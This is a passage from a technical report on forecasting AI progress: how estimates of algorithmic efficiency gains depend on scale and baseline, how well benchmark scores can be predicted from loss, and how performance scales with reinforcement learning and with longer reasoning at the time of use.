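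Very little of the 3,360-fold total was measured directly. The Transformer's measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, though the second figure probably already involves extrapolating the LSTM curve a little beyond its last run. The remaining factor of 116 combines an assumed 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs with a factor of about 58 from extending the curves.

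Epoch AI describes the extrapolation as heroic because it covers five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation for the LSTM is even longer. To match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP on these curves, about eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM in the experiment used.

A small error in slope therefore changes the total greatly. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Such an error is quite possible, because the difference is only 0.026 and the exponents that Porian and colleagues found for Transformers alone range from 0.092 to 0.106. Better tuning might have given the LSTM a steeper slope, even though the curves fit the data very well. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers,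 but the team found very little literature on scaling LSTMs.

The paper's claim that a few scale-dependent changes produced most of the efficiency gain is better supported than any figure for the gain's size. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes a total gain of 21,400-fold from an earlier version, which extended the curves to the compute of 2025, near 10²³ FLOP. On the current curves, moving from 1.3 × 10²² to 10²³ FLOP would only about double the gain, so new fits must have lowered the estimate by a further factor of about three. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* gives the earlier version's share for the two scale-dependent changes as 91%. That share hardly changed between versions, and it also held up when the team varied the exponents.

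The assumed 2-fold gain for mixture-of-experts designs may also be too low. Forethought cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain grew with compute. These results conflict, but even a 7-fold gain would raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. The reconstruction shows that diverging curves could explain the earlier estimate of 22,000, but its range of 485 to 35,860 is too wide to confirm that explanation.

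### Counting the same progress twice

A statement such as "efficiency rose 3,000-fold" is incomplete without a scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total gain since LSTMs may be only about 20-fold. The figure also depends on which model's compute sets the scale. In the last row of the table, the Transformer has 10²² FLOP, and an LSTM would need 3,200 times as much to match it. On the same two curves, if the LSTM has 10²² FLOP instead, a Transformer can match it with about 1/340 as much.

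The baseline matters just as much, because efficiency can grow exponentially for years relative to an old method without any improvement on current methods. Suppose a company trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer every year and never changes its methods. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, because the curves diverge as models get larger. If the gain over an ordinary dense Transformer is a constant 2-fold, as the team assumes, its efficiency relative to that Transformer does not grow at all.

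A forecaster who mixes the two baselines counts some progress twice. Suppose two Transformers are trained with identical methods, one with 10²⁰ FLOP and the other with 10²². Compute grows 100-fold and the advantage over LSTMs grows from 540-fold to 3,200-fold, so effective compute, in LSTM terms, grows about 600-fold. Putting that 600-fold increase into the LSTM formula lowers the loss from 3.09 to 2.68, which is correct. Putting it into the Transformer formula gives a loss of 2.56, which a Transformer would need six times as much compute to reach. The second prediction is too low because the Transformer's steeper curve already includes its growing advantage over LSTMs.

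This mistake is easy to make because efficiency trends tend to start from old models, while scaling laws come from recent ones. A forecaster can avoid it by keeping one baseline throughout, or by measuring efficiency against current methods and using the current scaling law.

A related error is to assume that efficiency would keep doubling about every 7 months if compute stopped growing, because some of the gains behind that rate came from the growth in compute. Using the earlier version's figures, Forethought compares the 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the path of growing compute with a 155-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling time rises from about 7 months to about 13, and nearly all of the slower progress still comes from the one-time switch to Transformers.

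### Methods that need a large model

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, by Jack Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago, divides improvements into compute-independent methods, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent methods, which help mainly in large models. The team classed the Transformer, mixture of experts and two ways of making attention more efficient as compute-dependent. Attention is the step in which a Transformer uses information from earlier tokens. They estimated the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold from the original translation results, in which the smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the best rival for English-to-French translation used 7.7 × 10¹⁹.

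They then tested several methods on GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, training each for 50,000 steps. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain. A value below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
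| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Multi-query and sparse attention hurt the smaller model but barely hurt the larger one, as the team expected of compute-dependent methods. But neither method had a reported gain at either size, so the experiment does not show that they help at larger scales. The exact values are also doubtful. With both methods, the larger model's lowest loss was slightly below the baseline's, which should have given a gain above 1 under the team's formula.

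The compute-independent methods fit the scheme less easily, because their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, but a forecaster can't assume the 3.48-fold gain would hold for a frontier model.

If the best methods look useless in small tests, developers with little compute may never find them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), by Josephson of the Chicago team, reports an objection from Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought. Davidson argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress had not slowed even though few runs were at frontier scale. Josephson replied that an experiment on a few hundred top-end chips is small next to a frontier run but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier, and probably large enough to reveal a promising scale-dependent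 method. If so, companies need sizeable experiments to find such methods, but not full frontier runs.

### Public training races

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, running since 2024, to train a model about the size of GPT-2 Small as fast as possible. Entrants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text. Every record comes with its code and training curve, so the contest has produced an unusually complete log of small improvements.

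*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) used AI models to classify the records and estimate their training FLOP. Almost all the time saved came from using fewer operations. Better use of the chips made training only about 1.1 times faster, although the starting code was already highly optimised. The total gain was roughly 30-fold, or 1.6-fold a year.

The annual rate depends on the period chosen. Gundlach treats the contest's starting point as equivalent to GPT-2's methods of 2019 and spreads the gain over seven years. Entrants achieved it in about two, which implies a gain of more than fivefold a year. They could presumably draw on ideas that others had published since 2019, so the longer period makes sense for progress in the field as a whole. The shorter period shows how fast a group of motivated people can make progress on a small, well-defined target.

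At 10¹⁸ FLOP, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies almost the same annual rate as the speedrun, 1.58-fold for 2012 to 2023, and Gundlach admits that the match is suspiciously close. The match is partly a coincidence, because the 2012 to 2023 period includes the switch to Transformers. For 2019 to 2023, which both analyses cover, the ablations predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. Some of the difference may come from tricks that help only in the speedrun, and some from useful methods that the ablations missed.

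The contest also has a track for models of about 350 million parameters, where the gains were similar. A test at 1.5 billion parameters found similar but slightly smaller gains. Gundlach calls some of the improvements scale-specific, meaning that they work at one size and are unlikely to transfer to others. None of the improvements looks like the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. However, the rules limit what entrants can find, because a method that helps only in much larger models would never set a record.

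### Does frequent re-measurement solve the problem?

In November 2026, Davidson wrote the strongest reply to worries about scale dependence. Davidson was asking whether AI systems could set off a software intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves its own algorithms while the supply of chips stays fixed. Researchers often judge this by dividing the past growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. If scale dependence inflates estimates of efficiency growth, it also inflates the estimated chance of an explosion.

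Davidson accepts that the bias exists but expects it to be small, because companies probably compare each new model with methods that are only months or a year old. If a company discovers a scale-dependent method but measures its gain only after compute has grown 1,000-fold, most of the measured gain may come from the extra compute. If compute has only tripled, the extra compute can inflate the measured gain much less. In Davidson's invented example, the gain is 3.3-fold as the company measures it and 2.5-fold with compute held fixed.

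On the LSTM and Transformer curves, the Transformer's advantage grows as roughly the 0.39th power of compute. A company that switched from LSTMs to Transformers while tripling its compute would overstate the gain by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 15 if it had waited for compute to grow 1,000-fold. The curves for improvements made to Transformers since 2017 are almost parallel, so tripling compute would inflate the gain by only about 5%. Frequent measurement also updates the baseline, because a company that already uses Transformers compares new Transformers with old ones. The growing advantage over LSTMs then no longer affects the measured gain.

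So Davidson's reasoning works if companies measure efficiency this way, which is a guess, as Davidson says. The reasoning also does not help with the public estimates that outsiders have to rely on, which compare models many years apart.

Whether the remaining bias is small enough depends on how the estimate is used. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. That difference is minor next to the other uncertainties in projecting next year's model, but it could change the answer to whether an intelligence explosion will occur, because the odds are close to even. In simulations for GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an explosion occurred in 49% of cases, and the rate of efficiency progress was the largest single source of uncertainty.

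The fixed-compute figure may be too low, because the company in the example chose its 2026 methods for a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it had known it would have only 10²⁵ FLOP, it might have looked for methods that work better at that scale.

### Better data and company secrets

None of these experiments measures improvements in training data. Gundlach and colleagues used one dataset for every run, and the speedrun's rules fix the data. Keeping the data fixed makes sense because losses on different texts are not comparable, but better data may account for most of the progress.

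Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, got around the problem by scoring models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. They describe the two gains as mostly independent, which is true when the gains are measured in benchmark points but not when they are measured in compute. The separate compute savings multiply to 44-fold, while the measured gain from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, so here too the separate gains overstate the total.

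It is unclear how much of the 12-fold gain would remain in larger models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps it a lot. A very large model needs so much text that strict filtering would force the developer to train on the remaining text repeatedly. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute increased, until not filtering at all worked best. The ranking of datasets also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on an older and much smaller dataset, probably because the tests were multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A coding test might have reversed the order. Patel and Han did not study synthetic data (training text written by other models), which frontier companies use widely.

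Small experiments at a fixed loss also miss methods that make larger or different models possible. Gundlach and colleagues trained on passages of 128 tokens, where a method for handling long documents can't help. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives multi-query attention as an example. It performed slightly worse than ordinary attention on passages of the same length, but it used so much less memory that much longer passages became practical. In an ablation, it would appear to make the model worse. The experiments also leave out RL.

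Outside researchers can test only published methods, not those that companies keep secret, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* covers components only up to 2023. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that frontier companies regularly find many improvements of about 1.2-fold, some of 2-fold and occasionally one of 10-fold. Outsiders cannot check at what scale those figures hold or whether the gains multiply.

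Companies could settle much of this with runs that are cheap by their standards. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by Davidson and James Tillman, argues for publishing the relevant data. The most useful single experiment would be to train a model with this year's methods on last year's compute, as in Davidson's example.

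## Predicting task performance from loss and from reinforcement learning

A forecaster who has predicted a future model's loss still has to work out what the model could do. Pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of text, while a test covers one subject and usually marks each answer right or wrong. Reinforcement learning after pretraining also changes the model's abilities.

### From loss to a test score

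Researchers often test a base model on a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. Suppose the correct answer has a total loss of 3.0 nats, which means a probability of e^−3.0, or about 0.05. The three wrong answers have probabilities of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, so the model picks the correct one. A larger model cuts the loss on the correct answer to 2.3 and so doubles its probability to 0.10. But the larger model is also better at recognising plausible phrases, and it raises one of the wrong answers from 0.04 to 0.12. It now gets the question wrong, even though its loss on the correct answer has improved. (All these numbers are invented.)

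Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability is lost at each step between a model's output probabilities and its benchmark score. For every question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how closely the results of models from five open families correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the researchers used the log-probability of the correct answer. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for all the available choices. Scoring only whether the model's top choice was right weakened the correlation further. A forecast of a multiple-choice score therefore also has to predict the probabilities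 of the wrong answers, which scaling laws don't describe.

Predicting task performance from average loss on the training text is also uncertain because that average can differ from the loss on a particular answer. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that the average is still a good guide under controlled conditions. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 English and Chinese datasets. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whether they were small models trained for a long time or large ones trained briefly. But all the models had the same training data, tokenizer and basic design. The result therefore supports using loss in place of model size and amount of data within one training recipe, but doesn't show that two companies'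 models with equal loss will be equally capable.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

Some tests require the whole answer to be correct. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p²⁰, or e^(−20 × loss) in terms of the loss per answer token.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per answer token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
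|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 8 | 0.004% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily with each row of the table. The exact-match score stays near zero for the first two rows, then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true score of 1% has a better than even chance of getting none of 50 questions right.

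This arithmetic is central to a long debate. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden gains in ability come from how researchers score answers. They tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on multiplication and addition problems, where other researchers had reported such gains. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole number to be right, the improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but wrote many more test problems, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

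BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, uses 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on it appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but these disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the answers.

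Du and colleagues replied that some jumps remain when the metric is changed. On four of their datasets, including MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school maths word problems), every model scored no better than guessing until its pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to rise. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, the probability assigned to the correct answer also stayed flat until about the same point. The Brier score did improve earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without the model learning anything about the task. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75 (lower is better), though neither is more accurate than guessing.

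Later studies support the reply. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues, who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. The models abruptly began to learn the biographies at a certain model size, and also at a certain proportion of biographies in the mixture. Both changes appeared in the loss itself, which is a continuous measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary range, changed abruptly together in small models.

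So the metric explains many of the famous jumps, but not all of them. The difference matters for forecasting. If a jump comes from the metric, a forecaster can see it coming by measuring small models more finely. If there is a real threshold at a loss of 2.2, models with a loss of 2.5 contain little information about what will happen beyond it. (The value 2.2 applies only to the data and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used.)

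Smooth progress isn't necessarily predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the Brier score tracked compute no better than the correct answer's share of the probability among the choices, because both depend on the probabilities given to wrong answers. People also often care about all-or-nothing success, since a program with one wrong token may not run.

### Forecasting individual tasks

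OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early forecast at a developer's full scale. Shortly after GPT-4's training run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code. It used a scaling law with a floor on the loss, fitted to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

OpenAI also tried to predict an ability, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. The test was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. Instead of the usual score, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that work:

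−average(log pass rate) = α/C^k

Here α and k are fitted constants. On a logarithmic scale, a rise in the pass rate from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible long before a model can solve a problem reliably. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

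OpenAI registered this forecast before training finished, but it covered only problems that the small models could sometimes solve. Predicting the average logarithm of the pass rate also doesn't fully determine the average pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two problems with pass rates of 30%, but the average pass rate is 50% in the first case and 30% in the second. OpenAI also reported that accuracy on a test called Hindsight Neglect had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well.

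Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) report prediction errors for each task in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. Their "ladder" was 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four amounts of training text for each size. They used it to predict the scores of two much larger models with the same data and a very similar design. One had 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, and the other 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. Training the whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute used to train the two larger models.

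To predict each score, they first fitted the Chinchilla formula to the "task loss", the average negative log probability that the model assigns to the text of the correct answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts task loss into accuracy. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On four of the benchmarks, including MMLU, both predictions were within 2 points. The predictions were worst on ARC-Challenge, about 17% away from the actual score.

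Bhagia and colleagues could partly tell in advance which predictions would fail. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where a small model's loss fluctuated more between the last few checkpoints of a training run (correlation 0.82). The researchers scored models by comparing the probabilities of the full answer texts, which works even for small models. When the question instead lists the options and asks for a letter, models do no better than chance until they have several billion parameters, so a ladder of small models would have given no signal.

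There is some disagreement about whether predicting loss first helps. When Bhagia and colleagues skipped that step and predicted accuracy directly from model size and data, the average error was more than 30 points. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found the opposite at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. A simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy extrapolated better than the two-step method, in which errors can build up. The two groups used different formulas and tested different kinds of extrapolation. Krajewski and colleagues got their simple law by holding the number of tokens per parameter constant. Bhagia and colleagues' ladder models had at most 200 tokens per parameter, while their 7-billion-parameter target had over 570, so they had to extrapolate to a higher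 ratio as well as to a larger training run.

### How many tasks follow a law?

The researchers selected well-behaved benchmarks for these experiments. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) individually re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study in which average performance had followed a neat law. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

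Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset looked better than models trained on the C4 dataset when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models looked better, though the models and their test scores were the same. They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and some tasks had a clean trend in one study but not in the other. In at least one case, this was because the models in one study covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend.

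The 39% figure is the share of tasks that fit one kind of curve, which becomes a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. A task where performance jumps suddenly might still follow an S-shaped curve, although the rise is hard to predict from the flat beginning. The models were also fairly small, so some tasks without a trend may have been too hard for them. Even so, the method that worked for the average would have failed to forecast most individual tasks.

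van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, offer a way around the flat beginning. They give the small models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of the words hidden. A model that never solves a problem alone may solve it with half the solution in front of it, and its score then says something about how far it has to go. The researchers vary the amount of help, H, and fit one S-shaped surface to all the results, in which help and scale both push the score up. To forecast a large model, they read off the surface at the larger scale with H set to zero.

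They tested the method on the Delphi models, whose final loss Marin had predicted to within 0.2%. Without hints, these models score close to zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP, and the largest, at 10²³ FLOP, scores 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the scores of models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP gave a prediction 13 points too low. Including models with up to 10²² FLOP only reduced the error to 12 points. With hints from a stronger model that could see the solution, the prediction from the smallest models was within 3 points. Across several model families and three maths and reasoning benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

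An almost perfect forecast of loss therefore still missed half of the model's score on a maths test, and better measurement recovered most of that half. However, the method needs correct solutions or a stronger model to draw hints from. It suits exam questions better than open-ended work or unsolved problems, and van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet applied it to long tasks for AI agents.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces fixed formulas with a neural network that learns from many past training runs how accuracy tends to develop. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped law. But it needs the first part of an accuracy curve as input, so it is more useful for a training run in progress than for one that hasn't started.

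### A few abilities behind many scores

Most outsiders can't train a series of models of increasing size, but they can look up the scores of models that others have released. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 public base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. One combination, roughly an overall average, explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought this to about 97%.

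Their law treats these combinations as underlying abilities, S, and has two parts:

S = θ × log C + ν

score = σ(β·S + α)

In the first line, θ and ν are different for each family of models. The second line, which is the same for every family, passes a weighted sum of the abilities through σ, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1.

The second line does not include compute, so if a model already exists, its scores on ordinary tests are enough to predict its score on a harder one. Ruan and colleagues could therefore make predictions for GPT-4 without knowing its training compute, which OpenAI had not disclosed. They fitted a law for AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, to weaker models and used it to predict the scores of the strongest ones, including GPT-4. The typical error was about 1.5 percentage points on AgentBench and about 6 points on a second agent test.

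A model that hasn't been trained yet has no scores, so a forecaster also needs the first line, including the family's own θ. θ differs a lot between families. Ten times the training compute raised the main ability by 0.52 units in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.13 in its older OPT family. θ is in effect a measure of algorithmic efficiency, and it is unknown for a future family. A forecaster can use observational scaling laws to predict which skills will probably arrive together, but still has to estimate compute and efficiency to predict when.

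Ruan and colleagues also tested four tasks from the emergence debate. With so many models on one chart, performance that had seemed to jump instead rose steeply but smoothly. On two-digit multiplication, their predictions for stronger models were typically off by about 10 percentage points when based on abilities and about 35 when based on training compute alone. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1, with good results. But the law assumes that no test questions have leaked into the training data, and the study covers models that answer after simple prompting, not ones with extensive RL.

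*AI Cartography* (2026) separates a general factor from abilities specific to each benchmark and finds that the general factor grows strongly with scale, while some of the specific abilities hardly grow. This would explain why Lourie and colleagues found such irregular results on individual tasks even though the average was smooth. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) fills in missing scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, using whatever results are available for each model. However, it recommends Ruan and colleagues' approach when a model is stronger than all the others in the table.

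In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how well models with a given amount of pretraining can perform after the best available later training. Using about 7,000 models, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of finished models beat at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, that score is 83% on a test of following instructions, 42% on graduate-level science questions and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test.

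Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next. On four of the six tests it stayed roughly where it was, so newer training methods added little at a given level of compute. In mathematics it kept rising. Base models were already close to the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions. A forecast based on pretraining compute will therefore be more reliable for knowledge than for mathematics. They checked only levels of compute found in both periods, so their results support forecasts of later models more than forecasts of much larger ones.

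### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

The share of compute spent on reinforcement learning (RL) used to be small. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used about 100,000 GPU-hours for RL (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether RL follows a scaling law, as pretraining does.

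They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems that a program can check. Every 100 steps, they had it answer 1,000 similar problems that they had kept out of the training set, 16 times each. The pass rate, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is now RL compute in GPU-hours, and A and B are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula. R₀ is the initial pass rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

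The table uses an invented case with a start of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. Its last column gives the forecast from a straight line drawn through the first three results, with compute on a logarithmic scale.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 28% | 28% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 40,000 | 52% | 52% |
| 160,000 | 58% | 64% |
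| 640,000 | 59% | 76% |

For the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000. The actual results followed the extension closely. They did the same with a larger mixture-of-experts model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending it to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggest that chance moves the estimated ceiling by about 2 percentage points either way.

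The ceiling depends on how the developer trains the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Precision matters because the chips that generate the answers and the chips that update the model run slightly different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token, and RL is very sensitive to these differences. The formula that turns rewards into parameter changes also had a large effect on the ceiling, as did larger batches of problems, longer reasoning and a larger model.

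Other choices, such as how to average over answers of different lengths and how to rescale the rewards, mainly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. The most effective was a system that lets the model keep writing answers while its parameters are being updated. It works largely by leaving fewer chips idle, so some of the gain saves GPU-hours but not FLOP. A forecaster who measures training compute in FLOP would overstate algorithmic efficiency by counting the whole gain.

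The division between ceiling and speed isn't strict. When Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe and then undid them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed, and most of the difference was in speed. A fix that helps a weak recipe a lot may add little to a strong one, much as the separate savings in pretraining did not multiply.

Small experiments can also mislead in RL. Runs with small batches or short reasoning were ahead at first and fell behind later. Khatri and colleagues say that fitting the curve early reveals such reversals, because the fit estimates the ceiling as well as the current score.

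*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) expresses less confidence that the S-shape is useful in practice. Most developers with limited compute stop long before the plateau, and several groups have used the straight line instead. Both formulas fitted the early part of the paper's training runs extremely well, so a good early fit does not show whether a ceiling is near. In the invented example, too, the two formulas agree exactly over the first three rows but differ by 17 points in the last. In the paper's runs, extrapolation was reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning, where training was noisier.

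RL laws have thus been tested over a much shorter range than pretraining laws. Khatri and colleagues doubled the compute, or nearly tripled it for the larger model, whereas Marin's forecast of loss spanned a factor of 300. Khatri and colleagues also kept the same base model and training problems when they extended a run, and they measured success on problems of the same kind. The ceiling applies to that combination of model and problems, not to RL in general.

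Forecasters still need to know how the curve changes when the base model improves. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute, and had a much higher ceiling. Better pretraining evidently makes RL more productive. But two models are too few to establish a law, and Khatri and colleagues leave a formula that covers both pretraining and RL to future work. Without one, forecasters cannot calculate a future model's performance after RL from its pretraining loss. Some company models with about the same loss do differ widely in capability.

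### Reasoning for longer at the time of use

A developer can also improve answers without more training by letting the model compute for longer on each question. The model can write out its reasoning step by step before it answers, or try several times and choose among the results. Both methods generate extra tokens, which require more compute. At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

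Training uses compute once, while reasoning uses it for every answer. If training took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much training would take an additional 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for about 27 billion answers at 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP each. Longer reasoning therefore takes far less compute for a few difficult and valuable problems, but more training may be the better use of compute for a service that answers billions of questions a day.

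A forecaster can't add reasoning to effective compute as a fixed multiplier, for example by treating ten times as much reasoning as equivalent to three times as much training. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves for GSM8K which show that no single exchange rate holds even on one test. They compared models that answered directly with models that first wrote out their reasoning, and expressed each model's strength as the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. The last column below is derived from their two curves.

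| Model strength (FLOP) | Direct answer | With written reasoning | Extra training that would have the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2% | 3% | 1.5 times the compute |
| 10²³ | 7% | 19% | 11 times |
| 10²⁴ | 18% | 64% | about 80 times |

The last figure is very rough because it requires a long extrapolation of the direct-answer curve. Still, strong models clearly gain a lot from writing out their reasoning, while weak models gain almost nothing because they make too many mistakes along the way. Taking the most common of five reasoned answers helps much less. By the same method, it is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 1.4 at 10²³ FLOP and 1.8 at 10²⁴, and it uses five times as much compute per answer.

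The exchange rate varies even more between tasks, partly because some answers are easier to check than others. If a model solves a programming problem in 5% of its attempts and a program can test each solution, 14 independent attempts give it a better than even chance of solving the problem at least once. At a success rate of 0.1%, it would need 693 attempts. Krajewski and colleagues include repeated attempts in their scaling laws for accuracy.

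If nothing can check the answers, the model has to choose one itself, and more attempts may not help. Suppose that 30% of its attempts give the correct answer and 40% give the same wrong one. The more attempts it makes, the more likely a majority vote is to pick the wrong answer. Longer reasoning also can't replace missing knowledge of a fact such as a minor poet's birthplace. More pretraining might supply the fact, and the model could look it up if it had a search tool.

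Training and reasoning also depend on each other. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on the model's output during RL from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, progress was slower at first because each attempt took more compute. But the performance ceiling was higher, and the model eventually overtook the one with the shorter limit. A developer who wants a model to use a large reasoning budget well therefore has to train it with one, which takes more compute. A forecast of a benchmark score needs to include the reasoning budget, since the same model can score very differently at different budgets.

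## Efficiency growth estimated from released models

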